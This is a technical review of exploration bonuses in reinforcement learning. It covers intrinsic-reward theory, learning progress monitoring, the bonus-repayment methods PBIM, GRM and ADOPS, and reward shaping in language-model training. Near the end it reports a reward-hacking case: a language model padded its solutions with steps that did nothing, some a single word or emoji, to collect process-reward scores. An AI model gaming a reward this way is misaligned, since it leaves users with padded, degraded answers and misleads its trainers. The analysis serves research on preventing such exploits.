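An agent can collect all of a limited bonus and still explore badly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines which policies perfectly maximise each kind of bonus and compares the evidence those policies collect.

In this comparison, policy π is at least as good as policy ρ if a history collected under π can stand in for one collected under ρ. More precisely, for every n, a random procedure must be able to turn a long enough history from π into an imitation of the first n steps under ρ. The procedure cannot depend on which world the history came from, but in every possible world the imitation must match the probabilities of those steps under ρ to any desired accuracy. Policy ρ is dominated if π is at least as good as ρ but ρ is not at least as good as π.

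Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. In its first step, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off the machine's display. Play keeps the display on, showing a random colour and a digit that the agent controls. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. It initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

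Inspection dominates play, because someone with an inspecting agent's history can add random colours and perfectly imitate a playing agent's history. They can't do the reverse, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might ring later or never. If a policy inspects with probability s, someone with its history can reproduce the result of the inspection with a worst-case error of (1 − s)/2, however long the agent waits.

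| Bonus | How the payments add up | Best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Total over 64 steps or more | Never inspect |
| Surprise | Discounted | Never inspect |
| Empowerment | Discounted, or average per step | Never inspect |
| Information gain | Discounted | Always inspect |
| Information gain | Undiscounted total | All policies tie |

The count bonus favours play because the display keeps producing different observations, while an inspecting agent sees almost nothing but zeros. Empowerment favours play because the agent can choose the digit, which gives it 1 bit of influence each time the display changes. The case of surprise follows from the split into information and noise. At γ = 0.9, Viteri and colleagues' formulas give the following discounted totals in bits:

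| First action | Information | Noise | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1.68 | 1.00 | 2.68 |
| Play | 1.27 | 6.74 | 8.01 |

Every policy has an undiscounted information gain of 2 bits, which is all of the initial entropy. An agent that only listens will hear any alarm that rings, and during a long silence it becomes almost certain that none will. With discounting, inspection earns more than listening because it provides the information sooner.

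The alarm example depends heavily on the worst case. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that skipped the inspection assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to a later ring. Skipping the inspection would matter little to a designer who cares about average performance. If the delay had a maximum, the agent would eventually learn the answer by listening, and play would no longer be dominated.

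Viteri and colleagues' smaller examples have only two worlds and avoid this objection. In one of them, the agent can read an unknown bit or move to one of two states at random. A bonus for the entropy of actions and of state transitions is highest when the agent reads the bit with probability 1/3. In a similar example with a bonus for visiting a wide range of states, the best policies never read the bit. In both examples, an agent that misses the bit cannot go back to read it.

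### Bonuses that favour learning in small steps

Some bonuses reward any change in the agent's beliefs. Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three of these: the Brier reward, Σ(p − q)²; the Hellinger reward, Σ(√p − √q)²; and the absolute reward, Σ|p − q|. Here q is the belief before an update, p is the belief after it, and the sums are over the worlds. With discounting, all three favour inspection in the alarm environment.

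They favour different policies in another example, where the agent has to learn four random bits, so 16 worlds are equally likely. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in steps, γ = 1 | Three bits in steps, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 | 2.71 |
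| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 | 2.71 |

Under the Hellinger and absolute rewards, the agent earns more by giving up the fourth bit. Neither reward can exceed 2 for a single update, however much the agent learns from it, so several moderate updates can earn more than one large update. Information gain and the Brier reward telescope in expectation, so splitting up the same evidence does not change their expected totals.

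Splitting the evidence into small enough pieces can make the total absolute reward arbitrarily large. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and each hint moves the agent's probability for the first world up or down by 0.01. The agent needs 2,500 hints on average to become certain, and each hint gives a reward of 0.02, for an average total of 50. Learning the answer at once gives only 1, although the expected information gain is 1 bit either way. With the Hellinger reward, by our calculation, the hints give about 0.35 in total, less than the 0.59 for learning the answer at once.

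### When information rewards select the best explorers

Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many worlds, each has a positive prior probability, and rewards are not discounted, then under either information gain or the Brier reward, any policy that dominates another has a strictly higher total reward. Under the same conditions, if some policy can replace every other, the policies with the highest total reward are exactly those that can do so.

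The proof starts with a policy that dominates another. If their totals are nearly equal, the dominant policy's history can be reproduced from the dominated policy's with a small error on average over the prior. The error in any single world is at most this average divided by the world's prior probability. With finitely many worlds, there is a smallest prior probability, so a small average error means a small error in every world. For example, if the least likely world has a probability of 0.01 and the average error is 0.0001, the error in any world is at most 0.01. The alarm environment has no smallest prior probability, which is why all policies could tie there.

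The result extends to some infinite sets of worlds, provided that the initial entropy is finite and the set contains the limits of its sequences. The alarm environment does not meet the second condition. As the delay grows, its worlds approach one in which the inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does, and the agent does not consider that world possible.

Discounting can break the guarantee even with four worlds, as in the earlier choice between 1 bit now and 2 bits later. The guarantee also does not ensure that the agent's situation lets it gather all the evidence. If the first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other unavailable, no policy lets the agent learn both.

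These results all concern perfect maximisers with exact beliefs. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. In a planning study with 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version led to better evidence than the Brier reward in 18 cases. An earlier benchmark showed no wins over the Brier reward, and Viteri and colleagues say that a broad practical advantage has not been established.

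### Learning progress monitoring

Learning progress monitoring (LPM), the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes, replaces the belief over worlds with two neural networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

predicted log error before the update − actual log error now,

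where the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observation. If the update improved the prediction, the bonus is positive. As with Schmidhuber's proposal of 1991, pure noise allows no progress, so a well-trained error model makes the average bonus for it zero.

The first comparison of bonuses used handwritten digits. One image always led to itself, and another led to a random digit. LPM's bonus fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. AMA, an earlier method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and temporarily gave the two images different bonuses. EDT, a bonus for observations far from those earlier in the episode, stayed larger for the image that led to a random digit.

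In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions, agents received only the bonus as reward. LPM agents visited the most positions in both noisy conditions, averaging 1,434 over ten runs with a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 with an action that replaced the view with a random photograph. Without noise, EDT agents led with 1,276, and LPM agents visited about 1,269, as calculated from their reported average over the three conditions. LPM agents therefore covered more of the maze with noise than without it, which suggests considerable variation between runs.

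The researchers also tested a version of Mountain Car with continuous controls, in which one action hid the car's true state behind random numbers. They measured the share of 100 regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
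| Prediction error on ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but several other methods explored more when there was no noise. In the noisy version, LPM's lead over model disagreement was smaller than the standard deviation of its own results (14.6 points).

The researchers then tested the methods on three Atari games, each with and without an added action that showed random photographs. LPM had the best score in four of these six settings. In Space Invaders, the added action lowered LPM's score by 3.9%, while the method that scored highest without the action fell to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM agents began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. LPM's bonus had been fading, then jumped when the agents reached a new part of the game.

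### What LPM guarantees with learned models

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that the bonus is at least IG/c, where IG is the information gain and c is a positive constant. It also proves that the bonus is zero if the agent learns nothing. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and an exact Bayesian belief over the model's parameters. It compares the average log error under the belief before the update with the error of the best-fitting parameters after it.

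The actual program trains a single dynamics model instead of maintaining such a belief, and it estimates the earlier error with a second network trained on a short queue of recent errors. The theorem does not cover errors in either network, and the researchers acknowledge that robustness without the Gaussian assumption is difficult to analyse. A random photograph is not Gaussian noise around a predictable image, so the evidence that LPM resists such distractions comes from the experiments.

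Even under its own assumptions, the theorem gives only a lower bound, which ensures that learning produces a bonus but does not limit the total. The logarithm of an error has no lowest value, so each halving of the error adds another 0.69 to the total, however accurate the prediction already is. The program also gives a bonus at every step, while the networks change only at updates. With 64 steps between updates, an agent that repeats one transition can collect the bonus for the same improvement up to 64 times.

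LPM also does not penalize forgetting, so an agent could earn a bonus for relearning a room that its dynamics model had forgotten. The experiments did not test whether agents learn to do this.

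## Bonuses that are paid back or corrected

Under LPM, the agent keeps every bonus it collects. A designer can instead give each bonus in full and subtract all of it before the episode ends. The agent's actions still determine how much it collects, and therefore how much is subtracted, but the discounted total of its bonuses is zero in every episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a method, called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). GRM generalises PBIM so that the program can subtract each bonus sooner. A later method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), subtracts nothing afterwards and changes a bonus only when that bonus would alter which action looks best.

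### A charge on the last step

Number the steps of an episode from 0 to N − 1, and let Fₜ be the bonus for step t. PBIM pays F₀, F₁ and so on up to F_{N−2} as usual. On the last step it pays no bonus and deducts

F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ.

The later deduction for each bonus equals the bonus multiplied by 1/γ for every step between them, which offsets the discounting of the deduction. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode. The total deduction on the last step is 1.372 + 1.235 + 1.111 = 3.72. Discounted to the start of the episode, this is 0.9³ × 3.72 = 2.71, which equals the discounted value of the three bonuses (1 + 0.9 + 0.81).

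Without the interest, the program would deduct 3, which is worth only 2.19 at the start. The agent would gain 0.52, and it could gain more by delaying the end of the episode.

The agent makes decisions throughout the episode, so the method has to work from every step and not just from the start. At step t, the agent still has the remaining bonuses and the whole charge ahead of it. Discounted to step t, they add up to

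(Fₜ + γFₜ₊₁ + …) − (F₀/γᵗ + … + Fₜ₋₁/γ + Fₜ + γFₜ₊₁ + …) = −(F₀/γᵗ + … + Fₜ₋₁/γ).

Only the debt on earlier bonuses remains. If the agent can no longer change those bonuses, the debt is the same for every action, so the best action is the one that is best for the task.

The printed proof by Forbes and colleagues has a slip in the sum of remaining bonuses, where the discount from step t is written as γⁿ instead of γⁿ⁻ᵗ. With γ = 0.9 and t = 2, a bonus of 1 at step 2 would count as 0.81 in one sum and 1 in the other, so the two would not cancel. They do cancel with the right exponent, so the theorem stands. The 2025 paper on ADOPS restates PBIM with an extra factor of 1/γ in the charge, a slip that would matter in a program. In the four-step example, the charge would be 4.13, and the agent would lose 0.30 overall by collecting the bonuses.

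PBIM also fits the theory of potentials, although the program never computes one. Let Uₜ = Fₜ + γFₜ₊₁ + … be the discounted bonuses from step t to the end. Then Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, so any bonus is the discounted change in the potential Φₜ = −Uₜ. Grześ's remedy of setting the last potential to zero doesn't help here, because the starting potential depends on what the agent will do, and the total is still U₀, the full bonus. Forbes and colleagues therefore use a more general condition, which requires that the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ not depend on the action at step t. PBIM meets it by setting the last potential to −U₀/γᴺ.

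### Bonuses that later actions can change

The proof assumes that the debt at step t is already fixed. Forbes and colleagues call a bonus future-agnostic if Fₜ does not depend on any action the agent takes after step t in the same episode, though it may depend on the action at step t and on everything before it. Visit counts meet this condition, and so do the prediction errors behind ICM and RND, as long as the program does not recalculate an earlier bonus after updating its networks.

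Empowerment violates the condition when the bonus for reaching a state depends on how the agent acts afterwards. Suppose there is no discounting, and the program sets the bonus for step 1 only after the agent chooses its action at step 2. A varied action at step 2 earns a task reward of 10 and makes the step 1 bonus 2, while a repetitive action earns 9.5 and makes that bonus 1. Over the whole episode, a later deduction cancels the bonus in either case, so the varied action is better by 0.5. But the return from step 2 onwards includes the deduction and not the bonus, so the varied action is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the repetitive one 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. An agent that compares returns from the present step onwards will therefore choose the repetitive action.

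The condition doesn't restrict what happens between episodes, so an agent can still raise the next episode's bonuses by leaving a room unexplored or a predictor untrained. It gains nothing, because the program takes those bonuses back too.

### When the charge explodes

The interest grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The table gives the charge for a bonus of 1.

| Steps until repayment | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
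|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 1.65 |
| 640 | 622 | 24.7 |
| 4,500 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁹ |

The sums still cancel in theory. But an agent that trains a neural network on a reward of −4 × 10¹⁹ makes enormous updates, and adding 1 to a 32-bit floating-point number of that size does not change it.

Moderate penalties can also mislead the agent. Most exploration bonuses are positive, so under PBIM the agent receives small rewards throughout the episode and a comparatively large penalty at the end. Until it has learned how the penalty works, it may assign low value to the places where episodes end, including the goal in a maze.

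Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, in which the program subtracts the average bonus from earlier training, F̄, from every bonus. Suppose the bonuses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and F̄ is 1. The bonuses become −0.5, 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the last reward is 0.5/0.729 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.13, whereas without normalisation it would be −3.59. The discounted total is still zero, because the last reward exactly cancels the earlier ones. The size of F̄ therefore matters only while the agent is still learning.

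### Repaying bonuses sooner

GRM lets the designer choose when the program takes each bonus back. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the program deducts at step t. The agent then receives

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) Fᵢ/γᵗ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to t.

The matching function has to meet two conditions:

- The shares for each bonus add up to 1 by the end of the episode, so the program takes back every bonus exactly once.
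- The program never deducts a bonus before the agent has received it, so m(t, i) = 0 whenever i is later than t.

At step t, the agent's future bonuses and deductions add up to minus its remaining debt, as with PBIM. The only difference is that earlier deductions may already have reduced the debt. The original bonuses still have to be future-agnostic.

Forbes and colleagues tested matching functions with a fixed delay D. The program takes back each bonus D steps after giving it, or on the last step if that comes first. A delay of 0 cancels each bonus at once, and a delay as long as the episode reproduces PBIM. In the four-step example with γ = 0.9, the agent receives the following rewards.

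| Method | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.71 |
| PBIM | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3.72 | 0 |
| GRM, D = 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.23 | −2.35 | 0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −1.11 | 0 |

The paper's printed definition of this matching function is off by one and would fail to cancel one bonus near the end of the episode. The reward formula that follows it is correct.

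GRM cannot express every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies, although Forbes and colleagues also claim that it can. A GRM reward always totals zero, while the potential in the corridor gave every run a total of −3. Their proof also requires that no bonus is paid back in full on the step that earned it, but a bonus earned on the last step has to be. For ordinary potentials on states, adding a fixed reward of Φ(s₀) on the first step makes the claim true without affecting any decision.

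### DoorKey

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on DoorKey-8x8 with the count bonus α/n, which had made agents stall. Under PBIM or GRM, an agent gains nothing overall by waiting, and waiting still delays the goal. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training for three combinations of bonus weight and discount factor. The last column shows the training steps needed to converge at α = 0.025.

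| Method | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 | Never |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 | Never |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, D = 10, not normalised | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
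| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |
| GRM, D = 1, not normalised | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |

At α = 0.025, normalised PBIM lowered the average from 62.0 steps to 51.2, and the best GRM agent needed 35.7. But that GRM agent took almost as long to converge as the plain-bonus agent, and the same method failed completely at α = 0.02. A delay of ten steps was more dependable, with or without normalisation.

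PBIM's failure without normalisation is consistent with the size of the penalties that cancel its earlier bonuses. At γ = 0.995, a first-visit bonus of 0.025 at the start of an episode leads to a penalty of 0.62 after 640 steps. Forty such bonuses would lead to a total penalty of about 25, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A better policy doesn't avoid these penalties, but the goal's value is hard to learn when penalties this large arrive at the same time as the goal reward.

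Short delays have a different problem. If the bonus hardly changes from one step to the next, a delay of 1 leaves the agent with about −F(1 − γ)/γ per step, a small penalty for being in the high-bonus places where the designer wanted it to go. With normalisation, the reward becomes (F̄ − F)(1 − γ)/γ, so the agent earns a little by staying in places with a below-average bonus. After seeing the results, Forbes and colleagues used these biases to explain why normalisation helped in some settings and not in others.

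The significance tests in this experiment compare episodes from 16 copies of the environment that trained a single agent in parallel. They show that the trained agents differed, but not how much the results would vary between training runs. With single runs, a difference between 37.1 and 37.6 steps is weak evidence that the methods differ, but the gap between the plain bonus and GRM with a delay of ten is large in both settings with γ = 0.995.

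### Cliff walking

In the cliff-walking task, the start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row of a grid, with a cliff between them. Falling off gives a reward of −100, reaching the goal gives 100, and every other move gives −1. The best route takes 13 moves and gives a total reward of 88. An agent can learn this route without a bonus, so Forbes and colleagues used the task to check whether their methods remove the harm from an unhelpful bonus. They trained tabular Q-learning agents for 5,000 episodes with an RND bonus, and set RND's learning rate so low that the bonus would not disappear by itself.

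Without a bonus, the agents found the best route after about 500 episodes. Agents with plain RND reached similar returns only after about 4,000. Those with the normalised versions of PBIM and GRM learned about as fast as agents without a bonus. In final tests without random moves, three kinds of agent took the best route in all ten runs: those without a bonus, those using GRM with a delay of 1, and those using normalised GRM with the same delay. In the earlier experiment by Forbes and colleagues, agents with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM never reached the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM matched those without a bonus.

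The researchers also stretched the grid to 50 columns to test whether a repaid bonus helps when the goal is hard to find. In the first version of the experiment, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly higher returns than agents without a bonus, but none of the agents learned a stable policy. When the researchers repeated the test with 10,000 episodes, agents without a bonus were among the best, with returns of about 48. The cliff-walking results therefore support the claim that repayment limits harm, but the evidence that a repaid bonus speeds up learning comes mainly from DoorKey.

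### Information that outlasts the episode

Lidayan and colleagues object both to PBIM and to zeroing a potential after every episode, because the agent keeps what it has learned from one episode to the next. Suppose an agent can spend one episode looking for a shortcut. The search lowers that episode's task return by 3, and the shortcut raises the task return by 2 in each of the next 50 episodes. The search also earns a discounted total of 5 in exploration bonuses. PBIM subtracts these bonuses, so the composite return of the search episode is 3 lower than that of an ordinary episode. An agent that maximises the return of each episode, and has fully learned the effect of this subtraction, will not search. With a history potential that never decreases, the agent would search, because it would keep the bonuses and they outweigh the loss of 3.

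PBIM can therefore encourage exploration only while the agent's value estimates do not yet fully reflect the charge. Forbes and colleagues accept this and present it as an advantage, because the charge comes so late that the agent is slow to connect it with the bonuses and follows them until it does. They also acknowledge the risk that the agent learns about the charge before it has solved the task, and suggest that this is why normalised PBIM took 1.67 million steps to converge in DoorKey at α = 0.005, compared with 1.46 million for the plain bonus.

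The choice of delay involves the same trade-off. A longer delay postpones the discovery that the bonuses are worth nothing overall, but it also makes the charges larger, and large charges create false impressions.

### Correcting the bonus with estimated values

ADOPS does not need the total bonus to be the same for every action. Forbes and colleagues start from what a designer actually wants, which is that the best actions for the task stay best and all others stay worse. Write Q_E and V_E for the values of an action and a state in task reward, and Q_I and V_I for their values in bonuses. For a policy that is best for the task, the two conditions are:

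- Every action that is best for the task has a composite value, Q_E + Q_I, of at least V_E + V_I.
- Every other action has a composite value below V_E + V_I.

The paper writes the condition for the best actions as an equality and takes V_I to be the highest bonus return that any task-optimal policy can earn, so the best actions all tie.

The ideal correction requires the optimal values, which a designer rarely has. The practical version uses the values of the agent's current policy, as estimated by its critics, the networks that predict future reward. Many agents with exploration bonuses already train separate critics for task rewards and bonuses. For an action that leads to state s′ and earns the bonus F, the program calculates

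Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F.

Ω is the amount by which the action's composite value falls short of the state's. If Q_E is below V_E, the action is worse for the task than the current policy, and the program adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus when the action would otherwise look too good. If Q_E is at least V_E, the program adds max(0, Ω), which raises the bonus when the action would otherwise look too bad.

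For example, in one state γ is 0.9 and the policy chooses action A a third of the time and action C otherwise. V_E is 5 and V_I is 2, so the composite value of the state is 7.

| Action | Q_E | F | V_I(s′) | Composite before | Corrected bonus | Composite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7.9 | 2.1 − ε | 7 − ε |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5.9 | 1 | 5.9 |
| C | 5.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.95 | 1.05 | 7 |

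The plain bonus made A look best, although C is better for the task. After the correction, A falls just below 7 and C rises to 7. B keeps its bonus because that bonus did no harm.

In general, the correction only makes a better action at least as attractive as the current policy, so the agent may have no strict reason to switch. Once it has switched, though, its old action looks worse by at least ε. The proof therefore assumes that the learning algorithm never settles on an "unstable" policy, in which changing the action in one state would be no worse before the change and strictly better after it. A policy that no single change can improve for the task is optimal, so with exact values and this assumption, the agent converges to an optimal policy for the task.

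ADOPS does not require episodes, because nothing has to be repaid, or future-agnostic bonuses.

### Why the necessity theorem allows this

As Bahrpeyma points out, the 1999 theorem rules out other kinds of shaping reward only if they have to be safe in every environment. ADOPS bases its correction on value estimates for the particular environment, so the correction changes when the environment or the task reward changes. The theorem's counterexamples only work for a shaping reward that stays the same when the environment changes, so they do not apply to ADOPS.

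Forbes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bonus equal to the task reward. This bonus is harmless, although it is not a potential difference. GRM would cancel all of it and lose its useful information. They say the ideal version of ADOPS leaves it unchanged. By our calculation, this is exactly true only when outcomes are certain. For example, if the best action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, V_E and V_I are both 5. When the reward is 0, Ω is 5, and ADOPS adds a bonus of 5 that was not in the original reward.

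### Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a larger environment than DoorKey or the cliff, where agents rarely score without an exploration bonus. All agents used PPO with an RND bonus, a discount factor of 0.99 for bonuses, and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. The researchers ran each PBIM version once, each GRM version ten times, and every other method 20 times.

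The agents with PBIM never scored. Their charges reached the order of 10¹⁹, and both versions almost immediately learned to stand still with probability close to 1. Normalisation did not prevent this, because bonuses above or below the average still grow by the same factor. The cause follows from the formula, and the researchers observed charges of that size in the runs, so the evidence is stronger than one run per version would normally provide.

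The researchers tried different delays for GRM, found that shorter ones worked better, and chose D = 1. GRM still scored lower than plain RND, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031). PIES, which reduced the bonus's weight to zero by the middle of training, did well at first. Its final scores were lower than plain RND's, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

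Forbes and colleagues tested three versions of ADOPS. The basic version applied the full correction from the start. A version called ADOPES left the bonus uncorrected at first and gradually raised the weight on the correction from 0 to 1, because critics become more accurate during training. The third version was ADOPES with half the usual bonus. All three outperformed PIES (p < 0.0001 for each). All three also had higher average scores than plain RND, but the difference was significant only for ADOPES with the full bonus (p = 0.038). Because they tested three versions, one result at that level is modest evidence of an improvement over RND.

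ADOPES with half the bonus learned fastest. This supports the researchers' explanation that PIES started well because the usual weight on the RND bonus was too high for this game, and PIES happened to pass through better values as it lowered the weight to zero.

Scores alone cannot show whether ADOPS preserved the best policy, because nobody knows the best policy for this game. The researchers did not report whether the corrected agents still lingered next to hazards, a habit RND's developers had noticed. ADOPES uses the uncorrected bonus for much of training, so its guarantee can apply only near the end, once the correction has full weight.

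### When the value estimates are wrong

PBIM and GRM need only a record of the bonuses already given, but ADOPS depends on the accuracy of its critics' estimates. In the example above, C is better than A for the task by 1.5, but after the correction it leads by only ε, which Forbes and colleagues set to 10⁻⁷, smaller than any realistic error in those estimates.

Suppose the critic estimates A's task value as 3.5 instead of 4. It still correctly ranks A below the policy's average of 5, but the program calculates Ω = −0.4 instead of −0.9 and lowers the bonus only to 2.6. A's true composite value is then 4 + 2.6 + 0.9 = 7.5, and the agent prefers it to C. If the critic instead estimates 5.1, the program treats A as a good action and leaves its whole bonus in place. Overestimating A is harmless only while the estimate stays below 5, because the program then removes more of the bonus than it needs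 to.

A small error can also cause a disproportionately large loss, because the correction lowers a tempting bonus only until the action is just below a tie, however bad the action is for the task. If A had a task value of −100 and a bonus of 107, its composite value before the correction would again be 7.9, and the same error of 0.5 would make the agent prefer A.

A larger ε would give some protection. With ε = 1, the target composite value for A would be 6, and an error of 0.5 would leave it at 6.5, still below C. However, the program would also remove more of the bonus from harmless actions. This remedy follows from the formula, but the researchers did not test it.

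The estimates are least informative before the agent has found any task reward. If the critic gives every action the same task value, the program treats them as equally good and raises the bonus of any action that ranks below the others. With exact bonus values, repeated corrections would make all the actions tie, and the bonus would no longer guide the agent. If the bonus critic's estimates lag behind the corrections, the agent keeps some guidance, but nothing stops it from following a noisy television, because the program lowers an action's bonus only when its estimated task value is lower. EIPO has a similar weakness when neither of its policies has found the reward.

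Forbes and colleagues discuss approximate critics only briefly, arguing that if the approximation error is bounded, learning with ADOPS converges in the worst case as it would without the added reward. They do not derive how large an error must be to change the ranking of actions, and the example shows that for some actions a very small error can change it. Actions like B are safer because their bonuses were too small to change the decision in the first place. B's composite value is 1.1 below C's, so an error of 0.5 in B's estimated task value would not change the agent's choice.

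## Exploration bonuses in training language models

ADOPS relies on critics that estimate the value of each action. Many programs that train language models have no critic and instead sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their scores. This comparison can remove an added reward entirely or magnify it.

### A response as a series of actions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The prompt is the first state, and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. The next state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, so transitions are deterministic. The episode ends when the response ends, and the model receives the task reward only at that point, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

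A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has nothing to do with GRM. The model writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε),

where r stands for the rewards in the group and ε is a tiny constant. As *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets out, every token in a response gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, their advantage is 1.73 and that of the others is −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

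Hard prompts give no guidance until the model happens to solve them, which is the sparse-reward problem. Designers also worry that a model will settle on one style of solution and stop trying others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists the bonuses researchers have tried in response, including policy entropy, count-style bonuses, RND and scores for how much a response differs in meaning from others. Other designers reward intermediate steps to give the model feedback before the final answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added component gives the model something new to exploit.

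### What the group average removes

The following derivation is our own. Suppose a designer gives every partial response a potential Φ, sets the potential of every finished response to zero, and does not discount. The shaping rewards for a response to prompt q then add up to

0 − Φ(q) = −Φ(q).

This total is the same for every response in the group because they all start from the same prompt, so subtracting the group's average removes it. It also does not affect the standard deviation.

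For example, suppose a prompt has potential 0.3 and its four responses earn task rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. With shaping, the totals are 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, which average −0.05. The differences from the average are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, the same as without shaping. GRPO therefore makes the same updates with or without the potential, however informative it is.

Shaping can therefore help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual tokens. The return following a choice in state s is R − Φ(s), where R is the task reward and Φ is the potential. Suppose the potential is the model's chance of success, which is 0.25 at the prompt and 0.75 after a good first step. If the answer turns out wrong, the first step gets −0.25 and the rest of the response gets −0.75, so the part that went wrong is penalized more. The potential only makes the updates less noisy and doesn't change their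 average. An accurate critic would already provide the same benefit.

### Step scores and repeated steps

An early attempt to reward steps failed in a similar way to the bicycle agent. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added scores from a process reward model, a second network that estimates whether each reasoning step is correct. They trained with PPO, which does have a critic. Since almost any step earned a positive score, the language model could raise its return without limit by writing more steps. It learned to fill its solutions with steps that contributed nothing, some just a single word or an emoji.

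Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so an extra step can never increase the total reward. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last step gets nothing. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, for a total of 0.9. Repeating the first step adds a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the total stays at 0.9, whereas the sum of the raw scores would rise from 2.4 to 3.3.

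The table gives the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| With raw step scores (after one epoch) | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The remedies clearly removed the harm, but the evidence that step scores then helped is much weaker. Across six models, training with step scores and both remedies changed MATH accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points compared with rewarding correct answers only.

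Delta makes the total equal the first step's score, so the total is limited but not constant. It also breaks the rule that later actions must not change earlier rewards. The score for step k is deducted from the reward for step k − 1, so the return from step k onwards still includes the full score. The scores can therefore guide every step, but they can also mislead the model. The experiments weighted a correct answer at 5 and a step score at 1. By our calculation, a step that scores 0.2 higher is worth choosing even if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by almost 4 percentage points.

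### DIVER's diversity reward

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, explicitly claim the 1999 guarantee for their method, DIVER, which rewards a response for differing from the others in its group. One measure of difference is textual diversity, the average of 1 − BLEU over the other responses, where BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences. The other is equational diversity, the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response.

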